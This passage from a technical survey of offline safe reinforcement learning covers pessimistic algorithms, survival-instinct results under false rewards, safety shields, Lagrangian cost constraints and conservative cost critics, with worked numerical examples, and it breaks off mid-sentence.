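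Behavioural cloning copies the majority and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, which gives the lowest possible value to any state with no recorded action at that time step, earned the best possible return, 0.92. It earned the same with every reward set to zero, with random rewards, and with the signs reversed so that lava earned 1 and the key earned −1.

With reversed rewards, the algorithm can still choose the path to the key, which is the correct one, because the records end when the agent touches lava. No action is recorded after that point, so the algorithm assigns the lowest value to what follows. Only the key path continues to the final step and avoids this penalty. The reversed rewards give the lava path about 2 more than the key path, so the lowest value must be more than about 2 below zero to outweigh the difference.

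Li and colleagues then trained about 16,000 agents to test five methods on larger tasks. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. Both train the critic to give the policy low values that still fit the data. The others were CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return and has no explicit pessimism. The table gives scores on Hopper's medium data, where the behaviour policy scored 44.3 and cloning scored 53.3.

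| Method | True reward | All zero | Random | Negated | True reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 46.3 |
| IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| Decision transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 | – |

The negated reward penalizes the robot for staying upright and moving forward. ATAC trained on it still kept the robot upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the data. On data from an untrained policy, ATAC scored 30.5 with the negated reward and 5.6 with the true one.

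The researchers did use the true reward to select these policies. For each dataset and each false reward, they tried up to four settings and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. Someone with only falsely labelled records could not make that choice.

For CQL, the evidence of a survival instinct is weak. On Walker2d's medium data, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to between 1.2 and 14.5 with false rewards. However, Li and colleagues had also removed the recorded falls from the data with false rewards. When they removed the falls but kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1, so removing the falls was enough to cause the collapse. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable when no episode has a marked end. On HalfCheetah's medium data, which needed no such change, CQL scored about 43 with every false reward, close to cloning's 42.2 and well below the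 57.2 it scored with the true reward.

### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

"Survival instinct" is the researchers' name for a tendency to choose policies that remain within the data in the long run. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though its designer never wrote down a constraint:

maximise the return under the recorded reward, subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0.

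Here c equals 1 for a state-action pair outside the data and 0 for one inside it. Since c is never negative, the constraint allows no pairs outside the data.

The proof starts with the many reward functions that match every record but differ outside the data's coverage, where some are as low as −X. An algorithm counts as pessimistic if, with enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered alternative under all of these functions at once. One of them is the recorded reward minus λc, which penalizes the policy by λ for every departure from the data. A policy that does well under a large penalty must rarely incur it. A larger X lets the proof use a larger penalty, which leaves a smaller chance of departing from the data.

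The constraint applies to all future steps, not only the next action. In the grid, the data includes the move into the lava, so a rule that checks only whether the current action is in the data would permit it. The algorithm avoids the move because data is missing for the steps after it.

Li and colleagues prove the property for ATAC, PSPI and several other methods, including the one by Liu, Agarwal and colleagues that sets a threshold on how often a state and action appear together. They do not prove it for CQL, and they neither analyse nor test BCQ. The theory also assumes that the algorithm can find the best policy for its pessimistic estimates, which a neural network may fail to do.

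### When staying in the data is enough

Staying within the data reliably produces a good policy only if the data support few bad ones. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias and define it relative to a set of possible false rewards. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem for any reward in the set has a true return within ε of the best. For policies that solve the problem only approximately, the permitted gap grows with the error.

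They give three conditions under which this holds:

- The false rewards rank the policies that stay in the data in roughly the same order as the true reward does.
- The data come from an optimal policy, so the only way to stay in them is to act optimally.
- Policies that stay in the data for longer are closer to optimal. This "length bias" can arise when someone stops an episode as soon as it goes wrong, or prevents seriously bad actions.

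Positive bias doesn't require expert data. The Hopper data had it, and that data came from a partly trained policy. A good expert doesn't guarantee positive bias either. If an expert occasionally takes a terrible action, that action is in the data, and a policy that always takes it may satisfy the constraint.

HalfCheetah has no length bias, because every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs. On its medium-expert data, ATAC's score fell from 91.5 with the true reward to between 41.0 and 46.4 with the false ones. Diverse data can also weaken the effect, because the policy has more ways to stay within coverage. On Hopper's medium-replay data, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1 with the negated one.

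Li and colleagues estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the best known return by the difference between that return and the worst return obtained with the three false rewards. With normalised scores in place of returns and 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give a ratio of about 12 for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. Part of a method's success on D4RL may therefore come from how the trajectories in the data end, and training the method on false rewards helps to measure that part.

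The bias can also work against the designer. Li and colleagues warn that if the data favour unwanted behaviour, even the right reward may not produce the right policy. Their example is social prejudice in records, which relabelling the rewards may not remove.

### Do safe data suffice?

Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" when its data are safe. More precisely, if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will visit only safe states with high probability. The data can come from people or programs that sometimes acted unsafely, because one can delete the unsafe records.

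They tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot incurs costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. For each task, they compared the results with the best of several specialised methods, which were trained on the full data and given the cost limit. Normalised cost is the measured cost divided by the limit, so values above 1 are violations.

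| | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the limit, of 16 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Cost on the easier point-robot circle task | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| Highest cost on any task | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |

Deleting costly steps, a simple procedure, thus worked about as often as the specialised methods. But ATAC exceeded the limit on seven tasks, and its worst violations were much larger than those of the specialised methods. Li and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and suspect that the circle data are especially hard to learn from. They also chose the settings by measuring reward and cost in the simulator, and they did not test CQL or BCQ.

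The procedure also needs safety information, because someone has to label the unsafe steps before anyone can delete them. Unlabelled unsafe behaviour is treated as ordinary data, and CQL may even favour it. In the earlier example, where one action made up 90% of the data and another 10%, CQL chose the rare action only if it was worth at least 0.44 more. If the common action is dangerous and the reward doesn't account for the danger, the penalty biases the policy toward the dangerous action.

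Deleting unsafe steps can also hide a risk when outcomes are random. Suppose a treatment harms 10% of patients, and the harm is recorded on the same step as the treatment. Deleting those steps leaves only the 90% of cases without harm, so the treatment appears harmless in the remaining data. This violates the theorem's assumption that recorded outcomes occur with their true probabilities.

How the dataset records the end of an episode also matters. Li and colleagues removed falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data because a standard end marker sets the value of everything after the fall to zero. The fallen state then counts as covered, so a policy can fall and still stay within the data. In the grid, if the records marked the lava as an ordinary ending, BCQL would walk into it under the negated reward. It would receive 1 for the lava and expect no further loss, whereas the key would give it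 −1.

An end marker can also have the opposite effect. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, every episode originally lasted 500 steps whether or not the robot succeeded, so the data generally had no positive bias. Li and colleagues introduced one by ending episodes at success. The same behaviour can therefore appear covered or uncovered by the data, depending on how episode endings are recorded.

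Another problem arises when safe and unsafe actions are both available in the same state. For example, a car approaching a junction may brake or accelerate. If the dataset contains only braking, pessimism can lower the estimated value of accelerating, though with continuous controls this depends on the critic generalising correctly between the two. If the dataset contains both actions, a support constraint permits both, and the policy chooses between them based on reward alone. Identifying the dangerous action then requires further information.

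### Shielding the policy improvement

Galesloot and colleagues supply that information as a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. They use these and the data to build a shield, a rule that removes dangerous actions before the algorithm optimises the reward.

The shield first replaces each estimated transition probability with an interval. Its half-width is

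√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of times the action occurs in that state and δ is the permitted chance of error for one transition. The algorithm then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and calculates the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It forbids an action if the chance of failure is too high, even when the agent takes the safest possible actions afterwards.

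If the overall error chance is 0.1 and there are 1,000 possible transitions, the error chance for each transition, δ, is 0.0001. The half-width of the confidence interval is then 0.22 with 100 records and 0.022 with 10,000. If an action could lead to disaster but never did in 100 trials, its worst-case risk is about 22%, so a shield with a 20% threshold forbids it. The shield allows an action that cannot lead towards an unsafe state, however few records there are. Knowing which transitions are possible is therefore especially valuable when data are scarce.

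Galesloot and colleagues apply the shield to SPIBB by removing forbidden actions from the behaviour policy, sharing their probability equally among the permitted ones, and then running SPIBB as usual. This stops SPIBB from copying dangerous actions that have few records. They prove that, with high probability, every permitted action meets the threshold in the real environment.

That guarantee limits the risk of each action, not the total risk a policy accumulates. To keep the calculation manageable, the shield leaves out risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the threshold is 20% and an action carries a 10% risk of disaster, after which a safe course is available. The shield permits the action every time, and a policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster. The guarantee also requires at least one acceptable action in every state. When a state has none, the implementation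 permits the action closest to the threshold and others with similar risk.

Over 1,000 repetitions of each experiment on four simulated problems, the shielded version generally did better than the unshielded one with small datasets and performed similarly with large ones. The gain was clearest in a small Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, where the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

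In all four problems, only unsafe states had negative rewards, and the researchers judged safety by whether the average return was positive, so avoiding danger and earning reward were largely the same task. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases where a dangerous action earns a high reward, which is where a separate safety rule matters most.

### Learning only from a safe policy

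Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object that the constraints in methods such as BCQ and CQL "do not imply safety", because nothing excludes unsafe states from the data. Their method requires a behaviour policy that stays within a known safe set. This policy need not perform the task well, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements. It can be a hand-built controller with added randomness, or a model trained on records without unsafe states.

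Their target replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with

r + γλ ln Σₐ b(a | s′) exp( Q(s′, a)/λ ),

where b is the behaviour policy, mixed with a small amount of uniform probability so that no action has a probability of exactly zero. This is equivalent to choosing the policy with the highest expected value after a charge of λ times its KL divergence from b. The resulting policy takes each action with probability proportional to b(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

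The weight λ determines how much protection this gives. Suppose a safe action has a value of 1 and b = 0.99, while an unsafe one has an inflated value of 2 and b = 0.01. The policy takes the unsafe action 2.7% of the time with λ = 1 and 99.6% of the time with λ = 0.1. The behaviour policy makes unfamiliar actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, so even perfectly safe data don't guarantee a safe learned policy.

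Lim and colleagues compared their method with BCQ, CQL and others on CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. All the methods learned from the same behaviour policies, and the researchers measured danger by the pole's largest tilt. With discrete actions, their method reached the maximum return of 500, while most of the others failed or were unstable. Among policies with that return, theirs tilted the pole least. CQL also kept the tilt small in several settings, but its returns were poor.

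The new method became too cautious and performed badly when actions were continuous and the behaviour policy was learned from logged data. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned behaviour policy, which also weaken deep BCQ. The method is therefore most convincing where a trusted controller already exists, which is not the case for many datasets.

Both 2026 methods distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. Many practical limits, such as a maximum number of minor collisions per journey, instead allow some harm but cap the total. To respect such a limit, an algorithm has to estimate the total harm a policy will cause.

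## What happens when a Lagrange multiplier is added to a batch-constrained method?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to every step of a Markov decision process: a cost c(s, a), which is zero or positive. A car might earn reward for distance and incur a cost of 1 for each collision. The task is to

maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d,

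where d is the cost limit. The usual approach is to subtract cost from reward at an adjustable price, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it does not. In an offline method such as BCQ or BEAR, this price has to respond to estimated costs, and the resulting policies often break the limit or give up much of the reward.

### Cost critics and cost limits

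A cost critic Q_c estimates future cost in the same way that a reward critic estimates future reward. For a policy π it should satisfy

Q_c(s, a) = E[ c + γ Q_c(s′, π(s′)) ].

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) distinguishes soft constraints from hard ones. A hard constraint forbids violations at every step, while a soft constraint, like the one in the formula above, limits only their expected total. For example, a soft limit of 10 collisions per journey permits a policy that has none on nine journeys out of ten and 100 on the tenth.

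People usually state a limit for a whole episode, without discounting. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for example, limit the plain sum of costs in an episode. A critic trained with γ below 1 estimates a discounted sum, so the limit needs converting. If cost arrives evenly over an episode of T steps, a limit of d on the plain sum corresponds to a limit of

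(d / T) × (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

on the discounted sum. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 collisions becomes 1.0.

The conversion can fail badly when costs are spread unevenly over an episode. A policy that has no collisions in the first 500 steps and 50 in the last 500 exceeds the limit fivefold, but its discounted cost from the starting state is only about 0.07. Averaging its true cost values over all the states in the episode gives about 5, which reveals the violation. Xu and colleagues average over the states in the dataset, but the new policy may visit different states.

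### A price on cost

The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one formula:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to J_R. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J_R within the limit.

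Algorithms look for it by alternating two updates. The policy takes a step that raises J_R − λJ_C, and then the multiplier changes:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( J_C − d ) ).

With a cost limit of 10 and a learning rate η of 0.01, a policy with a cost of 30 raises the multiplier λ by 0.2 per update. The multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when the cost is below the limit and λ is already 0.

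The updates may never settle on one policy. Suppose a car has only two policies, a slow one with a return of 4 and a cost of 0, and a fast one with a return of 10 and a cost of 20, and the cost limit is 10. With a multiplier of λ, the slow policy scores 4 and the fast one scores 10 − 20λ. While λ is below 0.3, the fast policy scores higher, and λ rises because the cost exceeds the limit. Once λ is above 0.3, the slow policy scores higher and λ falls again. The best solution is to choose between the two with equal probability before each journey, which gives an average return of 7 and an average cost of exactly 10.

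When the learner can measure the cost of each policy it tries, the multiplier controls the average cost. Each update raises λ by at least η times the excess cost, so over K updates the average cost can exceed the limit by at most (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK). If λ rises from 0 to 5 over 10,000 updates with η = 0.01, the average excess is at most 0.05. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a result of this kind, but notes that it doesn't bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit or show that the policy converges. An offline learner lacks this guarantee because it can't measure the cost of a new policy.

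### Offline learning as a game

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, brought the Lagrangian to fixed datasets. They treat the problem as a repeated game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the multipliers, one for each constraint. In terms of reward and cost, each round goes as follows:

1. With λ fixed, fitted Q iteration, a form of Q-learning that solves a regression problem at each update, learns the best policy for the combined reward r − λc.
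2. A second procedure, fitted Q evaluation, estimates that policy's reward and cost from the data. It repeatedly fits a network to the target c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′)).
3. The multiplier player raises the price of any constraint whose estimated cost exceeds its limit, while keeping the total of all prices within a cap B.
4. The algorithm checks how much either player could still gain by changing its choice, and stops when the total gain is small enough.

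The method outputs a mixture of the policies from every round. At deployment, the user draws one policy at random before each episode. This lets the method reach a solution like the coin toss between the slow and fast policies.

The guarantee depends on a strong assumption about coverage. Le and colleagues take the ratio of how often any sequence of policies could reach each state-action pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. They assume that a discounted sum of the largest ratios, called the concentration coefficient, is finite. The coefficient is at most LM if the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M in every state and no policy can make any state more than L times as common as it is in the data. BCQ was designed for datasets that lack many actions altogether, where this condition fails.

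Even with good coverage, the theorem is weak for practical purposes. Its bound multiplies the estimation error by √γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2), which is about 995 when γ = 0.99, and by the square root of the concentration coefficient. It also allows the true cost to exceed the limit by 2(V + ω)/B, where ω is the stopping threshold and V = C + BG. C and G are the largest one-step values of the main objective and the constraint cost. As printed, this term stays above 2G however large B is.

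The experiments are more encouraging. On the FrozenLake grid, Le and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes from a shortest-path policy with random moves added. They set the limit on falls into holes at 0.1 per episode, about three quarters of the behaviour policy's rate. The learned policy stayed within the limit and did about as well on the main task as an online learner trained without the limit. (Since a fall counts as 1 and ends the episode, a bound that allows an excess of 2 is uninformative here.) The final mixture also met the limits on braking and on distance from the lane's centre in a car-racing task.

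Both datasets came from policies with a lot of randomness, which improves coverage. Xu and colleagues object that real data usually lack such variety, especially when actions are continuous. When they adapted the method to three simulated robots with continuous actions, it diverged on all three. They attribute this to incorrect value estimates for out-of-distribution actions.

### Damping the multiplier

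Multipliers can oscillate even when cost measurements are accurate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with control theory. The ordinary update is integral control, because λ adds up past excesses over the limit. λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and the cycle starts again.

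Their PID version adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a rising cost. With Δ = J_C − d, each update computes

I ← max( 0, I + Δ )

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max( 0, J_C − previous J_C ) ),

where the three K's are weights that the designer chooses. Take a limit of 10, weights K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1, and an accumulated excess I of 20. If the cost rises from 14 to 18, I becomes 28 and λ is 0.8 + 0.28 + 0.4 = 1.48. If the cost then falls to 8, I becomes 26 and λ drops to 0.06. With the integral term alone, λ would be 0.28 and then 0.26, so it would barely respond to either change.

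Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause very large updates. They train separate critics for reward and cost, since a single critic for r − λc would become outdated whenever λ changed. On several simulated robots, proportional control damped the oscillations and reduced violations during training, usually without lowering the reward. But the advantage may depend on the task, since *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID and ordinary versions on its own tasks, even after much tuning.

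Both studies were online, so the controller received measured costs. Offline, it receives the critic's estimate of those costs, and a PID controller responds faster to changes in the estimate, whether or not the estimate is accurate.

### BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian

Xu and colleagues built BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian as baselines for a method of their own, and Liu and colleagues later implemented both with PID multipliers. BCQ-Lagrangian keeps BCQ's generative model and adds a cost critic and a multiplier. A direct version repeats these steps:

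1. Draw recorded steps (s, a, r, c, s′) and update the autoencoder on them.
2. For each s′, let the decoder propose candidate actions and let the perturbation network adjust them. Choose the candidate a′ with the highest Q_r(s′, a′) − λQ_c(s′, a′), where Q_r is the reward critic.
3. Move Q_r(s, a) towards r + γQ_r(s′, a′) and Q_c(s, a) towards c + γQ_c(s′, a′). Both targets use the same a′, so both critics describe the same policy.
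4. Train the perturbation network to make adjustments that raise Q_r − λQ_c.
5. Estimate the policy's cost as the average of Q_c(s, π(s)) over the drawn states, and raise or lower λ according to whether it exceeds d.

BEAR-Lagrangian uses an actor instead of a list of candidates, and needs one multiplier for cost and another for the distance from the data, which BEAR measures by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The actor maximises

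Q_r(s, a) − λ₁Q_c(s, a) − λ₂MMD,

and after each actor update the multipliers change separately:

λ₁ ← max( 0, λ₁ + η₁ ( average Q_c − d ) )

λ₂ ← max( 0, λ₂ + η₂ ( MMD − ξ ) ),

where ξ is the permitted distance.

### When safe and unsafe records are mixed

A policy has to stay near the data for its value estimates to be reliable, and it has to stay within the cost limit. Xu and colleagues argue that it may be unable to do both when the data include unsafe behaviour. Suppose half the recorded actions in some state are safe and cost 0, and half are unsafe and cost 20. To keep the average cost within a limit of 5, the policy can choose unsafe actions at most 25% of the time, which makes its KL divergence from the data at least 0.13. If the designer permits a divergence of only 0.05, the policy must choose unsafe actions at least 34% of the time, for an average cost of about 6.9, so no policy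 satisfies both constraints.

BCQ's constraint is looser than the density constraint in this example. With ten candidates per state, the policy has at least one safe action to choose from 99.9% of the time. But if only 3% of the recorded actions are safe, all ten candidates are unsafe 74% of the time, and raising λ has no effect on those choices.

Deleting the unsafe records removes the conflict, but Xu and colleagues point out that it also removes high-reward steps that a policy could have combined with safe ones. For example, a fast stretch of driving can be worth copying even if the journey ended in a collision.

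### Two prices that rise by turns

In BEAR-Lagrangian, a conflict between the constraints also affects training. When the actor moves towards safe actions, it moves away from the data and λ₂ rises. The higher λ₂ pulls it back towards the data, where the cost is too high, so λ₁ rises. A compromise does not resolve the conflict. In the example with equal shares of safe and unsafe actions, a policy that chooses unsafe actions 30% of the time has a cost of 6 and a divergence of 0.08. Both exceed their limits, so both multipliers rise.

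Xu and colleagues report this pattern on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The cost was the torque that the robot applied to its joints. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one with higher reward. BEAR-Lagrangian's two multipliers rose alternately, which made the reward less influential. If both reach 9, for example, the reward gets only 1/19 of the total weight in the actor's objective. BCQ-Lagrangian did better, but its learning curves still zigzagged, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a similar cause.

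A PID controller may reduce the swings, but it cannot satisfy incompatible constraints. In tests by Liu and colleagues, both methods used PID multipliers and still averaged more than twice the cost limit on the Safety Gymnasium tasks.

### A price set by a biased estimate

Even if the constraints are compatible and training is stable, a biased cost critic can make the policy settle at the wrong cost. Suppose the limit is 10 and the critic's estimate is always 80% of the true cost. When the true cost is 11, the estimate is 8.8, so λ falls and the policy takes more risks. The multiplier settles only when the true cost reaches 12.5, which is 25% over the limit, because the estimate is then 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. If the estimate were 125% of the true cost, the policy would settle at a true cost of 8 and lose reward unnecessarily.

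Tuning the multiplier's updates doesn't fix this. A smaller learning rate or a PID rule changes how the multiplier approaches its final value, but it still settles where the estimated cost equals the limit. An online learner would measure a cost of 12.5 and raise λ, but an offline learner can't run the policy to find the discrepancy.

Minimising estimated cost tends to select actions whose cost is underestimated, just as maximising estimated reward tends to select actions whose value is overestimated. If ten actions all have a true future cost of 10 and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate is about 8.5 on average, and a policy that gives most weight to cost will choose that action. Raising λ gives errors in the cost estimates more weight in the choice of action, so it also makes the policy more likely to choose actions whose cost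 is underestimated.

Liu and colleagues consider this the main challenge for offline methods that estimate costs with Q-learning. Small errors in estimated reward rarely affect overall performance, because the policy only needs to rank actions reasonably well. Enforcing a cost limit also requires the size of the cost estimate to be accurate. If the estimate is too low, the penalty can become negligible, and if it is too high, the policy becomes overly cautious.

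### Why the lower of two critics is the wrong choice for cost

Many actor-critic methods train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target to counteract overestimation of reward. Doing the same for cost is risky because a lower estimate makes an action look safer, so Xu and colleagues use the minimum for their reward critics but not for cost.

The effect can be large because each target passes the error on to earlier states. Suppose two cost critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lower estimate is then about 0.056 below their shared average. If this happens at every step and γ = 0.99, the bias accumulates to about 5.6, so a true cost of 10 is estimated as 4.4.

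Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, report a much larger error in an online method, soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. Each step cost either 0 or 1, so with γ = 0.99 the true discounted cost had to lie between 0 and 100. The critic's estimate fell to about −800 and the policy's return collapsed. The actor was minimising λQ_c, and the estimate had no lower bound. Simsir and colleagues fixed the problem by preventing the estimate from going below zero. This rules out negative estimates, but the critic can still underestimate the cost, for example by estimating 2 when the true cost is 12.

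This failure occurred even though the multiplier used measured episode costs. A Lagrangian method can use a cost estimate both to set the multiplier λ and to steer the actor away from high-cost actions, and measured costs correct only the multiplier. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* gives a one-step problem in which the critic fails to identify an unsafe action. The measured cost keeps λ rising without limit, but no change to the policy lowers the actor's estimated cost, so the policy stays unsafe. In the offline setting, both the multiplier and the choice of action depend on the critic.

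### O3SRL

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes O3SRL, which replaces the continuously changing multiplier with one chosen from a short list. Like the earlier method of Le and colleagues, it is a game between a policy and a multiplier. O3SRL needs one run of an offline learner per round and no separate evaluation, whereas the earlier method needs two runs and several separate evaluations from recorded data, and errors in those evaluations can accumulate.

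It starts by moving the cost limit into the reward. A constant allowance of (1 − γ)d at every step has a discounted sum of d, so the Lagrangian equals the expected return under the shaped reward

r − λ ( c − (1 − γ) d ),

where d is the limit on discounted cost. With d = 5 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is 0.05 per step. If λ = 2.5, a step with reward 1 and no cost counts as 1.125, while a step with reward 1 and cost 1 counts as −1.375. Any offline algorithm can learn from these numbers without a separate cost critic.

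The designer then picks K possible multipliers, such as 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5, and gives them equal probabilities. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a multiplier λ from the list according to the current probabilities, and recompute the rewards in the dataset.
2. Train the policy on them, and obtain an estimate V of its value under the shaped reward.
3. Multiply the probability P of the chosen λ by exp(−ηV/P), then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

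Step 3 is EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options when the learner sees only the chosen option's result. It favours multipliers that give the policy a low value. If the policy exceeds the limit, a high multiplier lowers the policy's value, so that multiplier becomes more likely to be chosen. If the policy is below the limit, a high multiplier raises the policy's value because the unused allowance counts as reward, so that multiplier becomes less likely to be chosen. Dividing by P compensates for less frequent updates to rarely chosen multipliers. With five equal probabilities, η = 0.01 and V = −2, the chosen multiplier's probability rises from 20% to 21.6%.

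The theory shows that the average policy and average multiplier approach a solution of the game. The error is of the order of

the offline learner's error + √(K/T) + 1/K,

where T is the number of rounds. More multipliers reduce the error from using a list but take longer to compare. The proof multiplies the last two terms by 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 and K = 5 the final term is 20, which is too large to offer much assurance. The theorem also assumes that V is correct on average. A learner that misses the cost of an unsafe action would overestimate V, so O3SRL removes the separate cost estimate without removing the dependence on accurate values.

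The tested version takes two further shortcuts. It makes only ten updates to the policy in each round, starting from the previous round's policy, instead of training to convergence. It also returns the last policy, because storing every policy for the mixture would take too much memory. In the example of the slow and fast cars, the mixture would have a cost of exactly 10, but the last policy would have a cost of either 0 or 20. A neural network can often learn a policy with a cost in between. The short rounds may help, since a policy that trains alternately with λ = 0 and λ = 5 is in effect learning from an intermediate value of λ. That would also explain why a list of only two multipliers worked in the tests, though usually with slightly less reward than a list of five.

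A test on DroneCircle, in which a simulated drone follows a circular path inside a safe region, compared O3SRL with training on each of five fixed multipliers from 0 to 5. The base algorithm was TD3+BC, and the cost limit was 40. | Multiplier | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Second | 0.87 | 2.21 |
| Third | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| Fourth | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Highest | 0.42 | 0.00 |
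| Chosen by O3SRL | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Between the third and fourth multipliers, the cost falls from almost twice the limit to almost nothing. None of the fixed multipliers uses most of the allowed cost without exceeding the limit, but O3SRL does. This is good evidence for adjusting the multiplier during training, at least on this task.

The designer still has to choose the largest multiplier allowed. Chemingui and colleagues argue that if the best multiplier is positive, λ = 1 solves the dual problem equally well. The two-car example contradicts this, because at λ = 1 the slow policy always scores higher, and only λ = 0.3 makes the mixture optimal. The range also mattered in their own tests. On DroneCircle with a cost limit of 5, a maximum of 2 produced 13 times the permitted cost, a maximum of 5 produced 0.23 times, and a maximum of 10 produced no cost but earned less reward. Someone with only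 recorded data could not run the policies to find out which maximum is high enough.

With a cost limit of 5, O3SRL was the only method whose average cost met the limit on all eight of the main tasks, but an average can meet the limit even when one of the trained policies doesn't. On DroneRun, O3SRL's normalised cost over three training runs had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs can't be negative, so two runs must have had a cost of almost 0 and the third about twice the limit.

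## How can an estimate of cost be made conservative?

An offline Lagrangian method settles where its estimate of cost equals the limit, so it breaks the limit whenever that estimate is too low. One remedy is to make the cost critic overestimate cost, just as a cautious reward critic underestimates reward.

CQL's ordinary penalty would make a cost critic underestimate the cost of actions that the policy chooses more often than the data does. In the earlier example with two actions, the first makes up 90% of the data, the policy chooses each half the time, and α is 0.1. Suppose the true costs are 0.2 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. The penalty raises the first estimate to about 0.24 and lowers the second to about 0.10, so the more dangerous action looks safer.

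### CQL with the sign reversed

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore reversed the penalty's sign. Their cost critic minimises

α ( E[Q_c(s, a)] with a from the data − E[Q_c(s, a)] with a from the policy ) + ½ E[ (Q_c(s, a) − y_c(s, a))² ],

where y_c is the usual target for cost. In a table, the minimum is at

Q̂_c(s, a) = y_c(s, a) + α ( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 ),

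which is the CQL update with a plus sign in place of the minus.

In the example, the estimates become 0.16 for the common action and 0.90 for the rare one. The policy's average cost is 0.35 and the critic estimates it as 0.53, so the average estimate is conservative. But the estimate for the common action is now too low. As with reward, the bound holds for the average over the policy's actions, not for each action separately.

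### Rejecting risky actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues built this critic for online exploration, in which an agent learns by trial and error and should have few accidents while learning. A catastrophic failure incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else incurs a cost. The expected total cost is therefore the probability of failing in an episode, and the limit χ is the highest probability allowed.

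The method uses the critic in two places. A Lagrange multiplier charges the policy for estimated cost at each update, and the update may not move the policy further than a KL divergence of δ from the previous one. The agent also consults the critic before it acts. It draws an action from the policy and accepts it only if

Q_c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) ( χ − V̂_c ),

where V̂_c is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent failure rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative and no true probability could pass it. The practical version draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not any of them passes.

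This check applies to single actions, but the bound covers only the average. In the two-action example, a threshold of 0.18 would accept the common action, whose estimated cost is 0.16 but whose true cost is 0.20. The check also changes the policy from the one the penalty was based on, which chose evenly between the two actions. The agent now always takes the common action, and the critic's estimate is too low for that policy.

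Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

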